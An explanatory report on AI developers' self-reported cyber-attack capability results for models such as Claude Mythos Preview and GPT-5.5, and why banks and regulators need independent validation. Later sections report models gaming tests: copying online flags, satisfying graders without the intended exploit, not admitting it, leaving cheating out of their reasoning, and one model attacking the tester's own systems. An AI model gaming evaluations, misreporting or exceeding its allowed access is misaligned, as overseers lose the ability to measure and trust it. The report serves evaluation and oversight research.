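# Company-reported AI cyber capability results and the case for independent validation before financial institutions rely on them

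## What do AI companies report about their models' cyber abilities, and why do banks act on it?

AI companies such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of GPT) test how well each new model can find flaws in software and use them to break into computers. They publish the results themselves, mostly in a system card, the report they issue with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced on 7 April 2026, has more than 240 pages, seven of them on cyber ability.

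Banks have good reason to read those seven pages. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, ranks banks and payment systems among attackers' favourite targets and among the most interconnected parts of the economy. Banks also depend on long chains of software from outside suppliers, so a flaw in one shared component can expose many institutions at once. Defenders have to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one.

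The heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met the chiefs of the largest American banks to discuss Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. No outside tester had yet published a test of the model. Whether officials and bankers were right to act on Anthropic's claims, and how far they can rely on them, depends on exactly what the company had reported.

### The basic terms

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the model, describes a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and this one was a zero-day, meaning that FreeBSD's developers had not known about it. The system's file-sharing service accepted up to 400 bytes of incoming data into a space that held 96, and the excess spilled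 into neighbouring memory. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit, which is working code that uses a vulnerability to do harm. The exploit sent six requests to the server and added the attacker's key to the list of those that give full administrator access.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and that an attack needs both. A model can find a flaw without being able to exploit it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

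Developers measure these skills mostly on prepared targets. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The flag might be on a machine that runs a faulty web application and that the model can reach only over the network. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network on which an attack takes many linked steps. In one of OpenAI's ranges, the model must reach a computer that holds a failed print job, then use sensitive information from that job to get into another machine.

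A language model by itself only reads and writes text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's researchers used a simple harness to look for bugs. They put the target program and its source code in an isolated container, started Claude Code (the company's programming agent) and gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs, and each copy of it started from a different file, with the most likely files first. A final copy read the reports and threw out the trivial ones. The same model could do better or worse in another harness.

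Testers also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (small chunks of text) the model may read and write in one attempt. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack chain would take about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. The same number of tokens would cost $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though they might not finish the attack.

### Four kinds of evidence in one announcement

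Anthropic published three documents on 7 April: the system card, the technical post, and *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. The company said it would not release the model generally. The documents mix benchmark scores, counts of real flaws, selected demonstrations and forecasts, and a reader who treats these as equally strong evidence will overrate some of them.

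A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every task every time. Anthropic rightly drew little from this, because a test is saturated once a model gets everything right, and it can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. CyberGym was more informative. It tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source projects from short descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, scored 0.67.

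Mythos Preview was somewhat better than Opus 4.6 on that test, but it was far better on one that Anthropic built itself from flaws Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Carlini and colleagues. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that confines hostile code in a real browser, and nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

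Counting previously unknown flaws avoids one weakness of benchmarks, which is that the answers to old problems may have been in a model's training data. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", and that each of the major browsers and operating systems had some of them. The severity of those thousands was partly projected from 198 reports that outside contractors, paid by Anthropic, had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the remaining findings held up equally well, the total would include over a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The remaining findings may not hold up equally well, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the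 198 were probably not a random sample.

Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to avoid helping attackers. By 2 June the count had grown, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws. The count doesn't include the flaws the model missed, which a defender would most want to know about.

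Demonstrations describe single cases in detail. The best known is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that have gone missing in a network connection. Mythos Preview found that the code checked where an acknowledged stretch ended but not where it began. This was harmless by itself, but an attacker could choose a starting number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around and the number counted as both below one limit and above another. The system would then delete the last item on its list, try to attach a new item to it, and crash. Anyone who could connect to the machine could trigger this. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues add that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because the whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000.

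A case like this proves that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Anthropic was fairly frank about how it chose its cases. For another set of cases, the researchers gave the model 100 known Linux flaws, and it picked 40 as promising. More than half of its exploit attempts succeeded, and the researchers wrote up the two they thought showed its abilities best. They also reported failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them.

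The forecasts had the widest consequences and were the hardest part to check. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". Carlini and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. They expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

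OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, updated on 24 April (OpenAI, 2026), reports strong results on prepared tests and weaker results on real software. GPT-5.5 saturated the company's professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and passed 14 of 15 cyber range scenarios (93%), up from 73% for the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. The company also had GPT-5.5 work for days at a time on widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers. The model produced credible leads and some partial exploits, but no complete working exploit chain. OpenAI therefore rated its cyber capability "High" rather than "Critical". Models rated "Critical" can, for example, produce working zero-day exploits against many hardened systems without human help.

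The two companies' documents seem to put Mythos Preview far ahead, reporting that it exploited every major browser while the other company's model produced no full exploit. Some of this gap may come from differences in testing, because each company chose its own targets, harness, budget and standard of proof. The UK's AI Security Institute later ran both models through the same tasks, and their results were close.

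### How the claims reached the banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners of Project Glasswing, which were mostly technology companies such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to the model to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. So at first, most financial institutions could only read about the model.

The meeting in Washington took place on Tuesday 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at short notice. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Most public accounts of the conversation rely on unnamed people, though White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed on television that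 the meeting took place. According to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the officials raised no specific threat to financial institutions, but they told the bankers to take Anthropic's Mythos model seriously and urged them to run it against their own systems. By the end of that week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it, and on Friday 10 April the Bank of Canada met Canada's large banks about the risk.

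All of this came before the first published outside test, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which appeared on 13 April. Officials may have had more to rely on than Anthropic's word. The company had been talking to the US government about the model and had let outside groups, including some government bodies, test it before the announcement. Its system card summarises what some of these groups found in cyber tests, without naming them, and reports that the model failed to take over a simulated industrial network. Officials may have known more than they said, but everyone else could read only Anthropic's own account of the model in that first week.

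On 14 April, a day after the Institute published, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey told an audience at Columbia University that Anthropic "may have found a way" to break open the whole field of cyber risk (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). People who repeat the quotation often leave out the "may". Bailey was asking regulators to work out the model's implications quickly. By the end of that week, the model had become the main subject at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, 2026).

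Bankers sounded calmer on that week's earnings calls, which American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* quotes. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said "We have the model" and described defensive work with Anthropic and other suppliers. Dimon said the model showed "a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed". Some security specialists thought from the start that the alarm was overdone. In American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, Alex Stamos of the security start-up Corridor called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick".

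Access stayed uneven for months. On 29 May Bailey said British banks still could not use Mythos Preview, apparently because of a delay involving the US administration, Reuters reported. In the United States, five banks had said they had access, according to a letter that House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to six bank chiefs on 8 June. To explain their concern, the Democrats repeated Anthropic's phrase "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", which the company had first published two months earlier.

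### Judging a threat and relying on a product

At the Treasury meeting, officials asked the banks to prepare for attackers who have such a model and to use the model themselves. A bank needs different evidence for each task.

Best-case results help a bank judge what an attacker might soon be able to do. An attacker can try 16 times and needs to succeed only once, so OpenAI's rule for passing a cyber range suits this purpose fairly well, even if alarms on a real network would expose some of the failed attempts. Acting on an inflated claim would also do less harm than ignoring a true one. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, relying largely on Anthropic's own account, advised companies on 15 April to patch faster, check their software suppliers, restrict access and improve detection. The firm's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) acknowledges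 that none of these measures is new, so a bank that took the advice because of an inflated claim would have paid for things it should have been doing anyway.

However, Bailey (2026) warned in a July letter to a parliamentary committee that patching much faster and more often raises the risk of errors and outages, even if nobody attacks. A bank can therefore start inexpensive, familiar measures on weak evidence, but it needs some idea of the size of the threat before it rebuilds its systems in response.

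A bank relies on a product when it lets the model's output decide a question, such as whether a piece of payment software is safe to put into service. A best-case result is nearly useless for that decision. The bank needs to know how many flaws the model misses in code like its own, how many false alarms its engineers will have to investigate, and whether next month's version will do as well. Under OpenAI's rule, a model passes whether it succeeds once in 16 tries or every time. Anthropic's closest figure to a miss rate comes from CyberGym, where Mythos Preview failed to reproduce about 17% of the flaws. Those flaws were all already known, and the model was given a description of each. A bank that scans its own code has no such descriptions, so its miss rate could be much higher.

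Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan could begin testing the model on their own systems in April. British banks still had no access at the end of May. The published documents gave them enough information to start preparing for attacks, but they had no way to find out whether the model would work on their systems.

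## Why can outsiders not simply check a company's result?

To repeat a test of an AI model, an outsider needs the model, the software it attacked, the harness and instructions used, and a record of the failed attempts. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people outside the company and its partners could get very little of this. There were good reasons for some of these gaps, and Anthropic has since filled a few of them.

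### Restricted models and secret flaws

The security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. But they objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They wanted to know how often the model reports flaws that don't exist, which Anthropic had not published. They also noted that most of the early users make widely used software, the kind of code the model was best trained on. It is probably weaker on unusual code, such as regional banking software, and few of the people who know such code could try the model on it.

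Confidentiality terms covered the programme, so the partners could not easily share their findings with outsiders. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic later loosened those terms to let partners share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to release it only to a small set of companies.

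Outsiders sometimes cannot test a model in the form the company tested, even when the model is on general sale. Anthropic studied how well its models turn recent security patches into exploits, and found that its public models could build some of these exploits when their safeguards were turned off. A customer who repeats the test gets the model with its safeguards on, so the test does not measure the same capability.

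Secrecy about the flaws is easier to justify, because almost none of them had patches in April. Carlini and colleagues admitted that it made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial substitute, they published cryptographic hashes of about 15 reports and exploits. A hash is a short string that a public formula (here SHA-3) computes from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Anyone can then run the formula on the document and check that the result matches the published hash.

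A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document when it published the hash, because nobody knows how to write a different document with the same hash. It doesn't show that the document has any value, and Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Once a document is public, readers can test whether the flaw is real, but they still can't learn from the hash whether the model found the flaw alone, how many attempts it took, or how often the model was wrong elsewhere. Fifteen hashes are also weak evidence for a claim about thousands of flaws.

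Anthropic later began a much longer public list, which held 7,349 hashes by 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the exploit code, so readers could spot an empty file once it was published. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash. Anyone who wants to prove when a hash appeared needs a saved copy of the list.

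An outsider has already used the list to find problems. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed it in June. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted 27 published findings and ten more that Anthropic should already have published under its own 90-day rule. The FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing. Maintainers had patched several of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so they may have found those flaws without Anthropic's help. The November version of the list includes the FreeBSD flaw and dozens of others.

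It also partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by then, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate is high, but Anthropic hired the firms and, as with the 198 reports in April, the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. The figure also covers several Claude models and includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws.

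Some of the patched flaws matter to banks. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, a library that programs use to secure their connections. Anthropic said an attacker could use the exploit to host a convincing fake website for a bank. In April, nobody outside Anthropic could have tested this claim. The flaw now has a patch and a public identifier, CVE-2026-5194, so a bank's engineers can examine it.

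### Missing records and moving targets

Anthropic was fairly open about how it searched for bugs. Carlini and colleagues described the harness step by step, summarized the instruction without quoting it, and stated the number of runs for some searches. They did not publish the logs, and because the model filtered out weak reports, readers can't tell how many false or useless ones it produced. A bank would need that number to plan the work of running a similar search.

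Anthropic has shared more of its work on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could steal funds from 12 contracts that real attackers had recently robbed. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. Anthropic released the test harness and the data, so anyone can run the same cases on a model they have access to.

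Models also change under the same name. Anthropic credits some findings on its list to "an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview", and Epoch AI labels the announced version "Mythos Preview (April)" to keep it separate. When a model runs only on the developer's computers, only the developer can keep an old version available. An outsider who gets a worse result a few months later can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed.

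Searches for new flaws are also hard to repeat, even when a company is open about its work, because flaws are usually fixed after they are found. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found, so a second tester can't find it in the current version. The tester could search the old version, but a newer model's training data may include descriptions of the bug. A second search that finds nothing doesn't refute the first.

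Two searches can also differ in target, timing, tools, the operator's setup and luck, according to *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The benchmark removes some of these differences by giving every model the same goal, the same starting point and the same real system, such as a phone or database, with no planted flaws. Even so, Irregular warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September, because the task may have become easier in between.

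### Four degrees of independence

These obstacles shrink as outsiders take over more of the test. A company can design and run its own tests, or it can run a benchmark that outsiders designed. Outsiders can also run their own tests if the company gives them access to the model. They have the most freedom when anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

**The company tests alone.** Most of the April claims came from tests like this, as did OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 on its own cyber ranges and Anthropic's study of recent patches. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Readers have to trust the company on how it chose the patches, ran the tests and scored the results.

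**The company runs an outsider's benchmark.** *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) contains 41 already patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many server programs. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then has 300 turns to build an exploit, each allowing one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Because the patch shows the model where the flaw is, the benchmark measures only the ability to exploit flaws.

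Many earlier benchmarks stop once the target program crashes. Lee and Brumley check for 16 separate capabilities, which they arrange in five tiers:

- running the faulty code;
- triggering the flaw, usually as a crash;
- reading and changing memory inside V8's sandbox, the walled-off area that holds a web page's objects;
- breaking out of the sandbox into the rest of the program's memory;
- taking control of the program and running any code, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab.

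Software does all the scoring, with no human or AI judge. To prove full code execution, for example, an exploit has to rename the program's main thread to a random string the grader has just generated, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The grader runs each exploit three times with the memory rearranged and gives credit only if it works every time, so an exploit that relies on a memory address copied from an earlier run will fail. In the main part of the study, models submitted 429 exploits with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

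Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the plain version of the test, where a flaw counts if any of three attempts succeeds. It succeeded on 16 in a coached version, where the harness also sends the model reminders, such as to keep going if it stops early. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two versions and reported 21 of 41, so the model must have exploited 13 flaws in both versions, five only in the plain one and three only in the coached one. The combined figure therefore counts every flaw exploited in at least one of six attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, credited all 21 to the coached version.

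No other model ran its own code on any flaw in either version. In Lee and Brumley's paper, GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when using OpenAI's harness, and The Decoder later reported two. By either count, Mythos Preview was far ahead on this task.

The result's independence depends on who ran the trials, and the accounts conflict. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee and Brumley write that they did all the experiments themselves and that Anthropic only supplied credits for using its models. Anthropic's account is more likely to be right, because the company had no obvious reason to invent a detail that makes its own result look less independent. The number of attempts reported in Lee and Brumley's paper also gives this account slight support. Anthropic's four models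 made five attempts at each flaw, of which Lee and Brumley used the first three, while the other companies' models made only three.

Even if Anthropic ran the trials, the researchers' check was still very useful. They could rerun the exploits and look for cheating in the transcripts, and keeping the first three attempts left little room to pick the best ones. But they could not tell whether Anthropic had made other runs that it didn't share, and they had to take its word for which model version produced the transcripts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled them on either point.

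Other researchers can check only part of the result. Lee and Brumley published the test and the transcripts of the public models, but not those of Mythos Preview. They also froze all the software the test depends on so that it will behave the same way in later years, but nobody outside Anthropic can freeze Mythos Preview. Repeating the test is also expensive. The Decoder put the cost of one full run at about $36,428 for Mythos Preview, compared with $3,075 for GPT-5.5.

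Brumley called ExploitBench "the first independent benchmark" of its kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026). It is independent in the sense that he and Lee designed it, but he is also a senior executive at Bugcrowd, which builds environments for training AI models in hacking and works with some of the leading AI labs. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 898 patched flaws, has closer ties to the developers. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to it alongside several universities, and Anthropic again ran the Mythos Preview trials. The model exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks.

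**Outside testers depend on the company for access.** The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation of Mythos Preview. A tester that runs its own evaluation chooses the tasks, the harness and the token budget, and sees the failures as well as the successes. That removes most of the doubts about ExploitBench. But Anthropic still decided who could test the model, which version they received and when. A bank without access could not repeat the Institute's work.

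**An outsider tests freely available weights.** Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

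Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Since then, anyone with enough hardware can run the same version in any harness, as often as they like, and keep all the logs. They can also find out how much it would cost an attacker to train the missing skills back in, which matters more to a bank than the original score.

The 90.5% figure is harder to check because it presumably belongs to a version trained on the cyberattack material, and outsiders would need that version's weights as well. Without them, outsiders can test the final model's performance but can't verify how far it dropped from 90.5%.

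No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the hacking test by early December. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among models with public weights on its Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That ranking does not show whether the hacking score is correct. Public weights make it possible for outsiders to check the score, but someone still has to fund and run the test.

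### What developers gain and risk

Outsiders rely heavily on the companies' word, and companies can benefit commercially from an alarming cyber result. It shows customers that the model is capable, gives security teams a reason to ask for access, and helps persuade investors that the company is ahead of its rivals. Restricting access to the model makes that access more valuable. A company can also benefit from a falling score, as Moonshot could present its drop to 81% as proof that it takes misuse seriously while still offering a strong model.

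But a company that reports a dangerous ability also takes on obligations. Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A strong test result may oblige a company to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. The company therefore has a reason to report less than it found, especially when a model is close to a limit such as OpenAI's line between "High" and "Critical".

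Outsiders would have trouble catching a company that did this. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many of the frameworks' limits depended on words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so a company can decide that its model hasn't crossed them.

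The US Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law, using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

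The inquiry's reported subjects do not include benchmark scores, so it is not evidence that the cyber results are false. It does show that the legal risk is real. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

It would have been reckless for Anthropic to invent results, because Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, were among the launch partners named in Anthropic (2026) and could try the model themselves. The company had also promised to publish the documents behind its hashes. Selection is much less risky, because a company can write nothing false and still choose which tests to run, which successes to describe and when to stop looking. Those choices can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, so a bank can't correct for them by taking a fixed amount off every score.

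## How can an honestly reported score still mislead?

Even a company that publishes every test it runs can report misleading scores, because benchmarks measure hacking ability indirectly. A program called a grader checks for a visible sign of success, such as the right flag or a server that has stopped responding. A model can produce that sign without the skill the testers want to measure. A model that has the skill can also fail, perhaps because it ran out of time or a safety filter stopped it.

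### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched the logs of its past tests for undeserved successes. It used AI models to flag suspicious runs, and people then checked every success that CAISI reported as cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) divides the cases into contamination and grader gaming.

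Contamination means the model had access to the solution. Many of the hacking-competition tasks in the Cybench benchmark have solutions posted online, and models with internet access sometimes found these and copied the flag. CAISI identified four such successes, which made up 0.3% of the runs. Three were by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one was by its older model o3.

That figure is a lower bound, because the search may have missed some cases. It also leaves out cases where a model's training data included a solution. The model can then answer from memory, and its log may look like honest work. Other benchmarks have had bigger problems. According to CAISI's *Background*, when the testing company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

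Grader gaming means satisfying the automatic scoring rule without doing the intended task. CAISI found it on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in web software. Some tasks required the model to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped. Several models overloaded the server until it crashed, which requires no understanding of the flaw. At least 4.8% of the runs on this benchmark succeeded by bypassing the intended flaw.

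The 4.8% is a share of all runs, so it can be a much larger share of the successes. If a model passed 20% of its runs, 4.8 points would be almost a quarter of its score. The cases also clustered in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models found the same loophole. With so few tasks, one faulty task can add nearly seven points to a score.

The models had not necessarily broken any rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the instructions had not told them to avoid looking up Cybench flags, or to use only the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. CAISI counts anything that defeats the purpose of the test as cheating, regardless of what the model understood. This makes sense for a measurement, but it means that a model can score worse than its rivals because it did the task as intended. CAISI has since added the missing rules, and it now limits internet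 access in its cyber tests to software packages and approved sites.

CVE-Bench's creators found loopholes in the public version too. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes how an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept solving a difficult task. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it contacted the server itself, and the grader counted any contact. Closing this loophole, which affected three tasks, lowered success rates by up to 10%.

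Nine other tasks asked for an attack on a database. The grader searched the database's logs for a certain command without checking that the command had ever run. The new version requires the agent to retrieve actual data, which lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. Someone comparing scores from the two versions could easily mistake the effect of this fix for a drop in ability. The tasks can also differ. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 and gives its models no description of the flaw.

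A score can't be corrected just by subtracting the share of runs in which the model cheated. An audit on the website moogician describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied answers from a project's history in 24.4% of its runs. Correcting for this lowered its score only from 81.4% to 76.2%, presumably because the model could solve most of those tasks without copying. The audit also confirmed 45 loopholes in 13 widely used benchmarks. None of these benchmarks is mainly a test of hacking, but their graders rely on the same kinds of automatic check that hacking tests use.

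### Attempts to cheat

Failed attempts to cheat are much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of attempts to cheat by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each run 475 times on capture-the-flag tasks. All five sometimes broke the rules unprompted, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, or probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%.

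These figures count attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating raised any model's score and can't be compared with CAISI's 4.8%. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand to keep cheating out of the scores. To the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but they can't be certain because they only know about the cheating they caught. The AI monitor that counted the attempts may also have missed some.

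When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. A developer that relies on either method will miss many cases, so a system card is more convincing if it explains who or what reviewed the full logs.

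It's unclear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI saw no such pattern and thinks the details of training matter more than ability. But researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work CAISI describes, gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings may be right, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, so a strong model can't use its skill to pass honestly.

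AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task during testing. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could not reliably estimate its usual measure, the "50% time horizon", for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and then estimates how long a task can be before the model's chance of finishing it drops to 50%.

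METR normally counts cheating as failure. On that basis, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

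None of these ways of scoring a cheating run is clearly right. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's conclusion depended partly on the company's own results.

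These were tests of general software work. Deciding how to score cheating is even harder in a hacking test, because some ways of cheating are also hacking. A model that breaks into the grader has failed the task, but a bank assessing the model's danger should still take the break-in into account.

### How test choices change the number

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result depends on the testers' choices, even when nobody cheats. The benchmark contains 898 patched flaws from open-source programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The testers gave each model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model had two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit that could run unauthorized code and read a secret flag.

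Models often captured the flag by exploiting a different flaw than the one assigned. Some came across an easier one nearby, and a few abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues therefore had AI judges read each successful run, and their main result counts only exploits of the assigned flaw.

They also switched off standard protections in the baseline test, including one that shuffles a program's memory layout so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. They then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on.

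| What counts as a success | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any route to the flag, protections off | 226 | 210 |
| Intended flaw only, protections off | 157 | 120 |
| Intended flaw only, protections on | 45 | 21 |

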